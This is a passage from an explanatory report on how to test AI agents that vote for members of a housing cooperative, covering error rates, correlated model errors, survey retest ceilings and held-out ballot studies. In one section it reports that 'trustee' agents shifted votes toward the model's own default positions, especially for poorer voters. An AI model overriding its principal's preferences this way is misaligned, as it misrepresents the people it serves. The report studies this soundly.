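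They help less when opinion is evenly divided. An agent that is right 62% of the time behaves like one that copies its member's vote 24% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) surveys research on how often a result stays the same when votes are randomly altered in this way, and reports that simple majority preserves the result most often among a reasonable class of rules for two options. Even so, if the members' own votes are as unpredictable as coin tosses, agents with 62% accuracy reproduce a large electorate's result only about 58% of the time. The true margin in such a vote is usually a tiny share of the electorate, and that share shrinks as the electorate grows.

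A larger membership can even make the result less faithful when a proposal needs a supermajority. If the cooperative required a two-thirds majority and every member wanted the renovation, these agents would produce an expected yes share of 62%, and the proposal would become more likely to fail as membership grew. Agents with the same error rate for everyone can therefore favour the status quo even when the language model has no bias.

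### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose the agents of yes voters err 38% of the time, as before, but the agents of no voters err only 30% of the time. The expected yes share becomes 47.6% (0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.30). With 100 members, yes, the side most members prefer, still wins about 27% of the time. With 10,000, it wins less than once in a million votes. A larger electorate makes random errors less likely to change the result of a simple majority vote, but when errors favor one side enough to reverse the expected majority, as they do here, it makes the wrong result more likely.

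These agents are better than the earlier ones on average, with individual fidelity of 65.6% instead of 62%, but the result changed because only the no voters' agents improved. If the yes voters' agents still err 38% of the time, the expected majority flips to no once the error rate for no voters falls below about 35%. A board that improved its interviews with only one part of the membership could therefore raise its fidelity score while turning a right decision into a wrong one.

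The board would need to measure the error rate separately for members who want yes and members who want no. One trial vote among 100 members would not be enough, because the difference between the two groups here is 8 points, and chance alone commonly produces a difference of 9.

One likely source of a lean is the language model's prior, a general estimate of what people want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that an agent starts from this prior and moves towards its member's preference as the member reveals more. The agent's expected estimate is λ × the member's preference + (1 − λ) × the prior, where λ runs from 0 for a member who reveals nothing to 1 for one who reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the agents' estimates.

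Suppose two members would accept rises in the monthly charge of 40 and 60 euros, the prior is 20 euros, and λ is one half. The agents report 30 and 40, so the group settles on 35 euros instead of 50. Adding a thousand members with the same views would not change this result. The pulls toward the prior would cancel only if members' views lay evenly on both sides of it.

Members might not correct this, because explaining their views takes effort. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, people whose views lie close to the prior reveal nothing, and people with similar views each leave the explaining to the other. People with opposed views reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from what they prefer. This is a mathematical result about two people, with no data from real members, but it suggests that agents may misread a large majority with similar views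 more than a group in open conflict.

With rankings, errors that favour no option can still produce a lean. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this while building a system to help a charity decide who should receive donated food. They collected roughly 100 pairwise choices from each donor, recipient, volunteer and employee, and trained a separate model of each person. The models predicted such choices correctly about 90% of the time. The researchers asked which voting rules would give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones, assuming that predictions confuse options close together in someone's ranking more often than options far apart.

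A group of 100 members is choosing among five options, A to E. Of these members, 55 rank the options in alphabetical order, and 45 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other option by 55 to 45. If agents swap neighbouring options one time in ten and never confuse a first choice with a last, an average of 5.5 of the 55 agents will put B above A. None of the other 45 will put A above B, because their members rank B first and A last. A's expected support against B falls to 49.5%, and in a large electorate with the same proportions B wins.

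Kahng and colleagues proved that any rule that follows pairwise majorities, including the Schulze method that Habermolt uses, can fail in this way even when the true margins are large. Under the Borda count, by contrast, when two options' true average scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. The charity's system uses Borda partly for this reason. But a result that withstands prediction errors may not be the one members would choose. On the true rankings above, Borda elects B by 345 points to A's 220, although 55 of the 100 members put A first.

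### Errors that agents share

Most of these calculations assume that agents make mistakes independently of one another. A secret ballot does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Agents that run on the same language model have far more in common than those people do.

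In the earlier example, 55% of members favour the proposal and agents are right 62% of the time. Suppose the language model also leans slightly on each proposal, making every agent two percentage points more likely to vote yes on half of the proposals and two points less likely on the other half. Over many proposals the leans balance, and agents on both sides still err 38% of the time. But on any one proposal the expected yes share is either 53.2% or 49.2%. With 100 members, the majority side wins about 55% of the time, almost as often as without the lean. With 10,000, it wins only about 52% of the time, compared with 99% without the lean. The lean is too small to notice in a 100-member trial, yet it removes the benefit of having more members.

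*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for voters who seek one correct answer and share an influence. As the group grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the influence pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. The paper also calculates that if the correlation between any two votes is γ, *n* voters produce as steady a total as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which many voters follow one source and the group's decision reproduces that source's choice.

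Running the same agent several times and taking its most common answer does not remove an error that every run makes. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude predict each real voter's choices five times, and all five predictions agreed for more than 99% of the voters.

Using different language models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Repeated runs of one model were near-copies, with a median correlation of 1.00, and openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. In the simplest version of their theory, if one judge is wrong 20% of the time, a committee of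 unlimited size with correlations like those between families would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

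In both studies, every model saw the same question, with the same correct answer. Agents for different members work from different notes, which should make their errors less alike, so a cooperative cannot assume a correlation of 0.6 or 1.00. It would have to estimate the correlation from its own trials, using many proposals as well as many members. A trial with ten thousand agents voting on one proposal would show the direction of the language model's bias on that proposal, but not whether the bias would be the same on the next.

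## Asking people more than once: how firm the reference preference is

The calculations so far count an agent as wrong whenever it departs from its member's answer. But members don't always give the same answer twice. If a member of the cooperative says yes to the renovation on Monday and no two weeks later, whether an agent that votes yes counts as right depends on which answer the tester uses. A tester needs to know how often members change their answers before attributing a mismatch to the agent.

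### How often people change their answers

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran 53 surveys that asked people the same two-option question twice, usually a choice between two candidates or policies. Only a few other questions came between the two askings, so no real event could have changed anyone's mind. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across the 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

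The rate of changed answers depends on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their position on environmental regulation, where a seven-point scale offered many more ways to differ. The rate also depends on how long people take to answer. With a two-second limit, people were about as inconsistent as if they had tossed a coin, and with a six-second limit, the rate was 26%. In a separate comparison without time limits, the rate levelled off at about 22% once people took ten seconds or longer.

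One explanation, proposed by the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964, is that many people have no real opinion on major issues, only what he called "nonattitudes", and answer more or less at random. If so, an agent representing them has no preference to match on those issues. The usual reply is that people do have stable views but questionnaires record them badly. Later researchers found that opinions look much steadier after correcting for this measurement error, for instance by combining answers to several questions on the same issue.

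In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) took a position between these two. On their account, people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A member may worry about both the monthly charge and the mould, and her vote may depend on which she thought of last.

Jenke and King doubt that bad questions explain most of the switching. They rewrote four questions to meet better survey standards, and none of the rewrites changed the switching rate significantly. They think much of the switching comes from randomness in how people choose. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then asked for votes in four contests. Always choosing A gives the best odds, but 45% of people did something else. These votes were hypothetical, so people may be more consistent when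 a decision affects them.

Much of the difference between people's answers remains when they are asked again. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed the answers of 2,057 Americans to the same questions about four weeks apart. They measured how far each answer was above or below that question's average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable and 39% was noise.

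A tester can reduce the noise by asking more than once and taking the most common answer. Suppose a member would say yes to the renovation 87% of the time. Two of her answers would agree about 77% of the time, the rate that Jenke and King found. The more common of three answers would match her usual view about 95% of the time, as long as her earlier answers didn't influence the later ones.

### What repetition misses

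Asking the same question again does not reveal a bias in its wording. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated a set of classic experiments with 2,058 Americans. In one, people's preference between two options depended on whether the question described the outcomes as gains or losses. In another, support for banning a car depended on whether it was German or a Ford. The researchers gave each person the same version again weeks later, and both effects reappeared. A person can therefore give a consistent answer that another wording would have changed. Earlier questions can also change answers, as Jenke and King found when they first asked people questions that drew attention to a candidate's age, race or gender.

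The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported what is now called preference reversal: people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A cooperative might likewise get one ranking of plans by asking members to choose between them and another by asking what each plan is worth to them. An agent that learned from the valuations could then fail a test based on the choices.

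People can also accept a position they never took. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden to rate 12 political statements on a tablet. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person, but the software had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. Their views then shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons for their supposed answers. The results held up in a second experiment with 232 people, in which those more involved in politics were no better at correcting the altered answers.

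Because of this phenomenon, called choice blindness, a board cannot fully rely on members to check their agents' notes for accuracy. Some members would approve a mistake and might later come to agree with it. Testers should therefore collect the reference preference before members see what their agents have recorded.

### The retest ceiling

The retest ceiling is how often people agree with their own earlier answers. Normalised accuracy is an agent's agreement with its member divided by the member's agreement with themselves. Suppose a member answers 20 questions twice and gives the same answer both times to 16 of them. Her ceiling is 80%. If her agent matches 12 of her first answers, its accuracy is 60% and its normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 0.75.

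That score means little without a baseline. Always giving the cooperative's most popular answer might match 11 of her answers, which would score 0.69 without using any information about her.

The word "ceiling" is also slightly misleading, because an agent can score above it. The member who says yes on 87% of occasions agrees with herself only 77% of the time, but an agent that always votes yes for her would match 87% of her answers, for a normalised accuracy of about 1.13. When 23% of people switch, the best possible agent could match anywhere from 77% of answers, if all the switching comes from people who answer at random, to 87%, if everyone is slightly unsteady. A normalised accuracy of 1.0 therefore does not prove that an agent is as good as it could be.

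*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) brought this measure into research on AI agents. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test, and played games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study reported that the agents predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

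A 2026 revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the raw figures in the second column below. The other columns are calculated from those figures. The last column shows where each method falls on a scale from 0 (the most common answer) to 1 (people's agreement with themselves).

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
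| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interviews clearly helped, but a normalised accuracy of 0.92 overstates how closely the best agents match the people they represent. Those agents closed about two-thirds of the gap left by always guessing the most common answer. Much shorter interviews may be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

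The games suggest a gap between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show through choices with something at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Agents given interviews and survey answers predicted these choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Part of the agents' error comes from the model, which made choices closer to pure profit-seeking than people did. Even so, an agent that does well on survey questions may not predict how its member would vote with their own money at stake.

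### Does the agent know the person?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the early scores reflected knowledge of individuals. They built twins from the earlier answers of Twin-2K-500 participants and gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins were only 0.014 more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. Personal data helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly. On each question, the correlation between people's answers and the predictions was 0.08 without personal information, 0.145 with demographic facts and 0.197 with the full set of earlier answers.

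Ahn and colleagues compared language models with an even simpler method that predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. This method was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, which shows that a method can score high accuracy by predicting what people in general think. A cooperative could not use it in place of agents, because it requires other members' answers and gives everyone the same prediction, so a vote that members would split 60 to 40 would become 100 to 0.

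The model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the other questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of these differences across the whole set.

Other studies report better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. The German survey asks about things like employment and household equipment, which are probably easier to infer from someone's other answers than a reaction to a new proposal.

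The best agents in the study by Park and colleagues also agreed more often with their own person (73%) than with the same model given no personal information (64%). Agents given only demographic facts agreed less often with their person (61%) than with that model (75%). These studies differ in their models, personal data and questions, so it is unclear which difference matters most. A community can run the same check by comparing each agent's ballots with its member's answers and with the answers the same model gives without the member's notes.

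### When the interview changes the member

An AI interviewer can influence the view it is supposed to record, because it chooses the questions and follow-ups and asks people to give reasons. Low and Duys illustrate this with a parent whose view on a social media ban depends on the opening question, but the example is not experimental evidence. The choice-blindness results make such influence more plausible, since explaining a position strengthened people's attachment to it. However, those participants were defending answers they had not given, so an interview about someone's real views may have a weaker effect.

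In the study by Park and colleagues, everyone was interviewed before taking the survey. If the interview pushed people towards the views they had just expressed, agents that read the transcripts would look more accurate than they should. The researchers also scored the agents against the answers people gave two weeks later, without another interview. The interview agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.5%, so a brief effect of the interview cannot explain much of their success. This test could not detect a lasting change in people's views, because that would have affected both sets of answers.

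To detect effects of question order, the cooperative could randomly assign some members to interviews that open with the monthly charge and others to interviews that open with the mould. If the two groups then vote differently on their own ballots, the order changed their views. If only their agents' ballots differ, the order affected what the agents recorded or how they used it.

Randomly assigning members to interviewers that run on different language models would show whether the models sway people in different directions. It would miss any influence that all the models share, so the cooperative also needs a control group that votes without an interview. Comparing this group's ballots with those of interviewed members would show the total effect of being interviewed, but not whether the interview misled people or helped them think.

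With 100 members, the cooperative is too small to test this well on a single proposal. Even if the interview had no effect, support for an evenly contested proposal would differ between two groups of 50 by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time. Each group would need about 390 members to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Several communities could pool their results, or one community could repeat the test over many proposals.

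### Asking agents to serve long-term interests

Even a firm answer may be the wrong target if the agent is meant to act as a trustee. Much then depends on the designer, as the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, described earlier, shows. For each trustee vote, the model scored the imaginary voter's future welfare from 0 to 100 after a yes and after a no. Some versions asked for a score for each of six five-year periods, and others asked for one short-term and one long-term score. A formula then combined the scores into a vote.

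Suppose a trustee agent scores one member's options on the renovation, giving voting yes 30 for the short term and 80 for the long term, and voting no 60 and 40. If both periods count equally, voting yes scores higher, by 55 to 50. If the short term counts for more than about 57% of the total, voting no scores higher. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the vote, even though nothing about the member has changed.

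The researchers used ten contested proposals and five on which experts largely agree. On the contested ones, the shift towards the model's default position appeared in all four models. The table gives the share of votes that matched the default:

| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

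The change was greater for poorer voters. Agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those above $100,000. On some issues, disagreement between voters almost disappeared. On universal healthcare, about 64% of delegate votes matched the default, compared with at least 96% of trustee votes in every model. But on the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet's trustees moved further from its default.

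On the five proposals on which experts agree, the trustees for Republican profiles clearly moved towards the experts, and agreement with them rose from 68% to 87%. But every model's default position on these proposals already matched the experts', so the trustees may have reasoned their way to the expert view or simply moved towards the default, as they did on contested issues. Separating these explanations would require proposals on which the experts and the model disagree. GPT-4o mini's answers also changed with how a proposal was phrased, especially on tariffs and genetically modified food.

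### Raw, informed or reflective preferences

A tester can choose among three reference preferences. A raw preference is what a member says now, without help. An informed preference is what they say after learning the relevant facts. A reflective preference is what they would say after time to think and to hear objections. A reflective preference resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "extrapolated volition", which Fulay and colleagues describe as the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate.

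The best argument for raw preferences is that the cooperative already accepts them. A member who votes in person does not have to pass a test on the engineer's report first. Raw answers are easy to collect and to check by asking again. But they are the most easily swayed by wording and passing moods, and they may rest on simple mistakes. A member might vote no because she thinks the higher charge is permanent, when it ends after ten years.

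Informed preferences correct such mistakes. They also make the test fairer when the agent has read the report, because the agent may differ from an uninformed member because of what the report says, not because it misread the member. But it is hard to decide what information is relevant. A report that describes the savings in detail and gives the cost one line will produce different informed preferences from one that does the opposite, so both sides should agree on the material before anyone reads it.

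Reflective preferences are arguably the best guide to what a member would stand by, but they are the hardest to measure. Reflection has no natural end, and two good discussions may lead the same person to different conclusions. Giving reasons can also change a view, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. If a model estimates the reflective preference instead of the member working it out, the model may fill gaps with its default position. Real discussion among members avoids that problem but takes the time that agents are supposed to save.

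For a technical proposal such as the renovation, informed preferences are probably the best main reference. The board could first ask everyone to vote, which gives it raw answers for comparison, then give the report to a random half and ask everyone to vote again. Suppose 35% of the members with the report change their vote, and 23% of those without it do. The report would then account for only about 12 points of the switching, because members also changed their votes without it. The board would also need to ask the informed members again after a delay, since informed votes may have a different retest ceiling from raw votes.

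## Comparing agents' ballots with members' own

Once the cooperative's board has decided which answers to treat as reference preferences, it can check the agents against them. The most direct check uses held-out ballots, which are members' own answers that the agents never see. It has five steps:

1. Members vote on a set of proposals themselves, without knowing that these votes will later grade an agent.
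2. The tester keeps the ballots, and anything that would give them away, out of the agents' reach.
3. Each agent learns about its member from an interview, written instructions or past choices.
4. Each agent votes on the same proposals, using the same text that its member read.
5. The tester counts how often agent and member agree, then scores some much simpler methods on the same ballots.

Members can also vote after building their agents. The Stanford students voted a week before, so the interviews could not have influenced their votes, but some may have changed their minds in between. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang did not tell them that the second set would measure the agents' accuracy, because people who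 knew might have followed their own instructions instead of choosing what they wanted.

Keeping the answers hidden from the agent is difficult. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interviews, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. An agent should learn from what its member says, but its score then partly reflects how much the interview overlapped with the test.

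### What a score has to beat

Suppose the cooperative's agents match their members on 68% of yes-or-no ballots. Random guessing would match about 50%. But if members split 70 to 30 on every proposal, predicting the popular answer for everyone would match 70%, so the agents would do better than chance but slightly worse than this simple rule. To keep the comparison fair, the tester should work out the popular answer for each member from the other members' ballots, so that nobody's own vote helps to predict it.

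Another simple rule predicts each person's vote from one fact about them. In national politics, that fact is usually party or ideology. In the cooperative, it could be the floor someone lives on, and the rule could predict that top-floor households always vote to spend money on the roof. If an agent predicts votes no better than this rule, the interview added nothing useful.

The same language model without the member's notes is also a useful baseline. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, this baseline matched 65% of choices, because many people choose between lotteries in similar ways. The best agents matched 74%, 24 points better than a coin flip but only 9 points better than the baseline.

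Researchers often omit these comparisons. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used language models to predict people's answers. Only six compared the predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of those six included the average answer as a baseline.

Another check is to score each agent against a different member's ballots. An agent that always gives the popular answer will match another member about as often as its own. If agents match their own members 68% of the time and other members 58%, their ballots reflect something specific to their members, even though always giving the popular answer would still score higher. Ahn and colleagues found that one set of predictions explained 4.4% of the differences between people. When they reassigned those predictions to the wrong people, the figure fell to almost zero, which shows that the predictions contained some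 information about individuals, but not much.

### Thirty students and ten proposals

The Stanford class tested its agents on shareholder proposals, which a company's investors vote on. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests using AI representatives for these votes because small investors face hundreds of proposals each year and mostly lack the time or willingness to study them.

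The thirty agents' average of 62% is about 186 matches out of 300. Independent coin flips would produce at least that many less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the agents were probably not guessing. But *Training AI to Govern for Us* compares them only with chance. An agent that always gave the more popular answer to each proposal would also score 62% if the students had split 62 to 38 on the average proposal.

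Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One belonged to the student who asked for ten questions that would be hard for her. The other belonged to a student who answered only a handful of questions, then told Claude to interview him about his values and challenge his replies. Claude summarised what it was learning as they went, and he responded to each summary.

Other students tried different methods. One gave five long answers, each with a general rule, the evidence the agent should use and the exceptions. Another asked the agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. A third had Claude write a "constitution" from the newsletters she followed. The class's organisers think hard questions and debate are probably a good way to train agents, but they want repeated tests of whether these methods keep working.

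The perfect scores are weak evidence for the two methods that the organisers singled out after seeing the results. The agents did better than random guessing, and if every agent is right 62% of the time, each has a 0.8% chance of scoring ten out of ten. The chance that two or more of the thirty would do so is then about 2.6%, which is unlikely but far more likely than if they were guessing. With random guesses, each agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 2,450. (The organisers put it at about 1 in 4,600, which would fit a class of 22.)

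Even 2.6% may be too low, because it was calculated as if every student were equally easy to predict. If half the agents were right 74% of the time and the other half 50%, the average would still be 62%, but the chance of two or more perfect scores would rise to about 17%. The students in the easier half might just have popular opinions, regardless of how they trained their agents.

Ten ballots are also too few to judge a single agent. An agent that is right 62% of the time will score below five out of ten in about one test in seven. Even among the students themselves, only about two of the thirty would have repeated all ten of their own votes if they changed their answers as often as the people Jenke and King surveyed.

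A repeat trial would randomly assign students to a debate or an ordinary interview and test their agents on new proposals. Detecting an improvement from 62% to 72% would take about 35 agents per method with ten ballots each, and more if some students are easier to predict than others. *Teaching the New Loop*, a later account of the course, lists the students' final projects, but none repeats the test.

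### Brazil, 2022

An earlier study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), used far more choices. Its data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw two policies at a time and picked the one they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula on the left and Bolsonaro on the right. The data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

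The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each training example gave a participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, along with one of their choices. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same five characteristics. Of the six models, all long since replaced by newer ones, Llama 2 was the most accurate at 76.7%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.4%.

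In this test, no model was given data on any choices made by the people it was predicting. The test therefore measures how well a model can predict someone's preferences from a few facts about them, which is a different task from representing someone after an interview.

The main baseline was the "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. Across all combinations of a voter's ideology and a candidate's policies, the six models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose Lula's policies, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, for which the bundle rule makes no prediction.

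These results show that the models learned more than party lines. It is unclear whether they learned about individuals, because the study did not compare them with a rule that always picks the more popular policy.

All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. The political gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of liberals in the sample did not fully explain it. Three models were slightly better at predicting younger people, and the models differed on whether they predicted women or men better. If a cooperative's agents had similar gaps, they would make more errors for some groups of members than for others.

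Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether predictions could improve an estimate of what all 267 participants wanted. They scored each policy by how often people chose it when it appeared, then compared the scores from a small sample with those from everyone. In a random 5% sample, about 13 people, each policy appeared in only about 13 comparisons, so its score was very noisy. The sample's scores explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

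This helps if a community can survey only a few members and wants to know what the rest think, but it doesn't show that each predicted ballot was correct. The 267 participants were volunteers, so the estimates don't describe Brazil as a whole.

Before fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever policy came first. After fine-tuning, swapping the order of two policies still sometimes changed the prediction, and in some cases the answers were consistent less than 70% of the time. A tester should show each agent the options in both orders and count how often its choice changes.

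### What newer models achieve

Newer models have not made demographic facts much more useful. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger open model, on other participants' demographic facts and survey answers, much as the Brazilian study did. Its accuracy was 62.2%, only about three points higher than always giving the most common answer. This figure is not directly comparable with the 76.7% from Brazil because many of Park and colleagues' questions had more than two options. The same fine-tuning reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers in place of demographic facts.

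More detailed information also narrowed some of the gaps in accuracy between groups. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. With interviews and survey answers, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers. The education gap shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

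Ellis and Huang tested which information helps an agent most. Participants' bonuses could depend on the agent's choices, which gave them a reason to take care. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and results were similar overall with GPT-5.4.

| What the agent had | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two earlier choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
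| A description Claude wrote from 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices themselves | 74% |

People's choices revealed their preferences better than their written instructions did. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions, provided the options in each pair were not too easy to choose between. A board could therefore interview members and also ask them to vote on a few past proposals, although choosing a renovation involves more considerations than choosing a lottery.

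The mix of questions also affects the score. Agents given the earlier choices matched 99% of decisions on easy pairs, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, but only 69% on hard ones. A test made up mostly of proposals that nearly everyone supports would give almost any agent a high score.

Members can't be relied on to spot the better agent. Ellis and Huang asked participants to choose between an agent given their instructions and one given their past choices. Where the two differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which chance could easily explain. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help design agents for home energy decisions. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but in a separate survey the agents' agreement with them was mixed, and the agents' answers were more similar to one another and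 more decisive than the people's. Fell warns that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much.

### Small changes to an agent's instructions

An agent's agreement score depends on its instructions as well as its model. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes an agent built to copy Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The agent's instructions summarised the firm's principles. With the right wording, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes to the wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the agreement rate.

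The 90% figure is probably too high for new proposals, because trying several wordings on the same 35 proposals and keeping the best one favours wordings that happen to suit those proposals. A fair test would choose the instructions using one set of proposals and score them on another. It would also score several reasonable wordings and report the range. The effect of the instructions can also depend on the model. When Ellis and Huang gave agents written instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

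An agent can also agree with an adviser without agreeing with the member it votes for. An investor who dislikes the ISS recommendations would be badly served by an agent that copied them perfectly. *DAO-AI* (2025) has a similar limitation because it compared an agent's votes with the group's final decisions. It covered 3,382 proposals in online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. The agent's median agreement with the outcome was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for human voters. An agent that always sided with the winners would score very well on this measure, even though it would vote against the wishes of every member in the minority.

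Even a person's own vote can be the wrong reference if the person and the agent chose on different grounds. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini recommended a party to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views and priorities. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, although only 15% reported voting for it. A formula that used experts' ratings of the parties' positions matched 20% to the AfD. Gemini may have misjudged the parties, but some respondents may have hidden an AfD vote, and others may have agreed with the party's policies but rejected it for other reasons. Comparing recommendations with votes cannot separate these explanations.

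### Strength, new issues and pressure

Scoring an agent by the share of votes on which it matches the member gives every vote equal weight, although members care about some far more than others. Suppose a member votes on a renovation and nine minor proposals, and her agent gets only the renovation wrong. The agent scores 90%. If she divides 100 points by importance, giving the renovation 55 and the others 5 each, it scores 45%. Testers could collect these points along with the held-out ballots.

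Held-out ballots may also be more similar than future proposals to the material an agent learned from. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those studies. In 40 studies it had not seen, it explained only 0.7%, while a model without this training explained 1.8%. A board can make its test harder by holding out whole topics, such as interviewing members about repairs and charges and then testing the agents on parking and pets, but it can't collect ballots on a problem that nobody in the building has thought of yet.

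Finally, an agent in this kind of test votes alone, so the test cannot reveal failures like those in the Stanford legislature. Discussion among agents can also give some members more influence than others for reasons that don't appear on their ballots. Anthis and colleagues found that simulated people had more influence if their agents were less cooperative or ran on Claude. A cooperative that plans to let its agents debate before voting should therefore record their ballots before and after the debate and compare both sets with the members' own.

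## Emulated electorates: right totals, wrong groups

While held-out ballots test agents one at a time, other studies rebuild a whole vote. Researchers create an agent for each person who voted in a real election or experiment, then compare the agents' vote totals with the recorded ones. The totals from this emulated electorate can come close to the real ones even when the agents badly misjudge some groups of voters.

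### A student vote repeated with language models

In an online experiment, 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich, such as bike lanes, festivals and gardens. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave the same ballots to agents running on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which newer models have since replaced.

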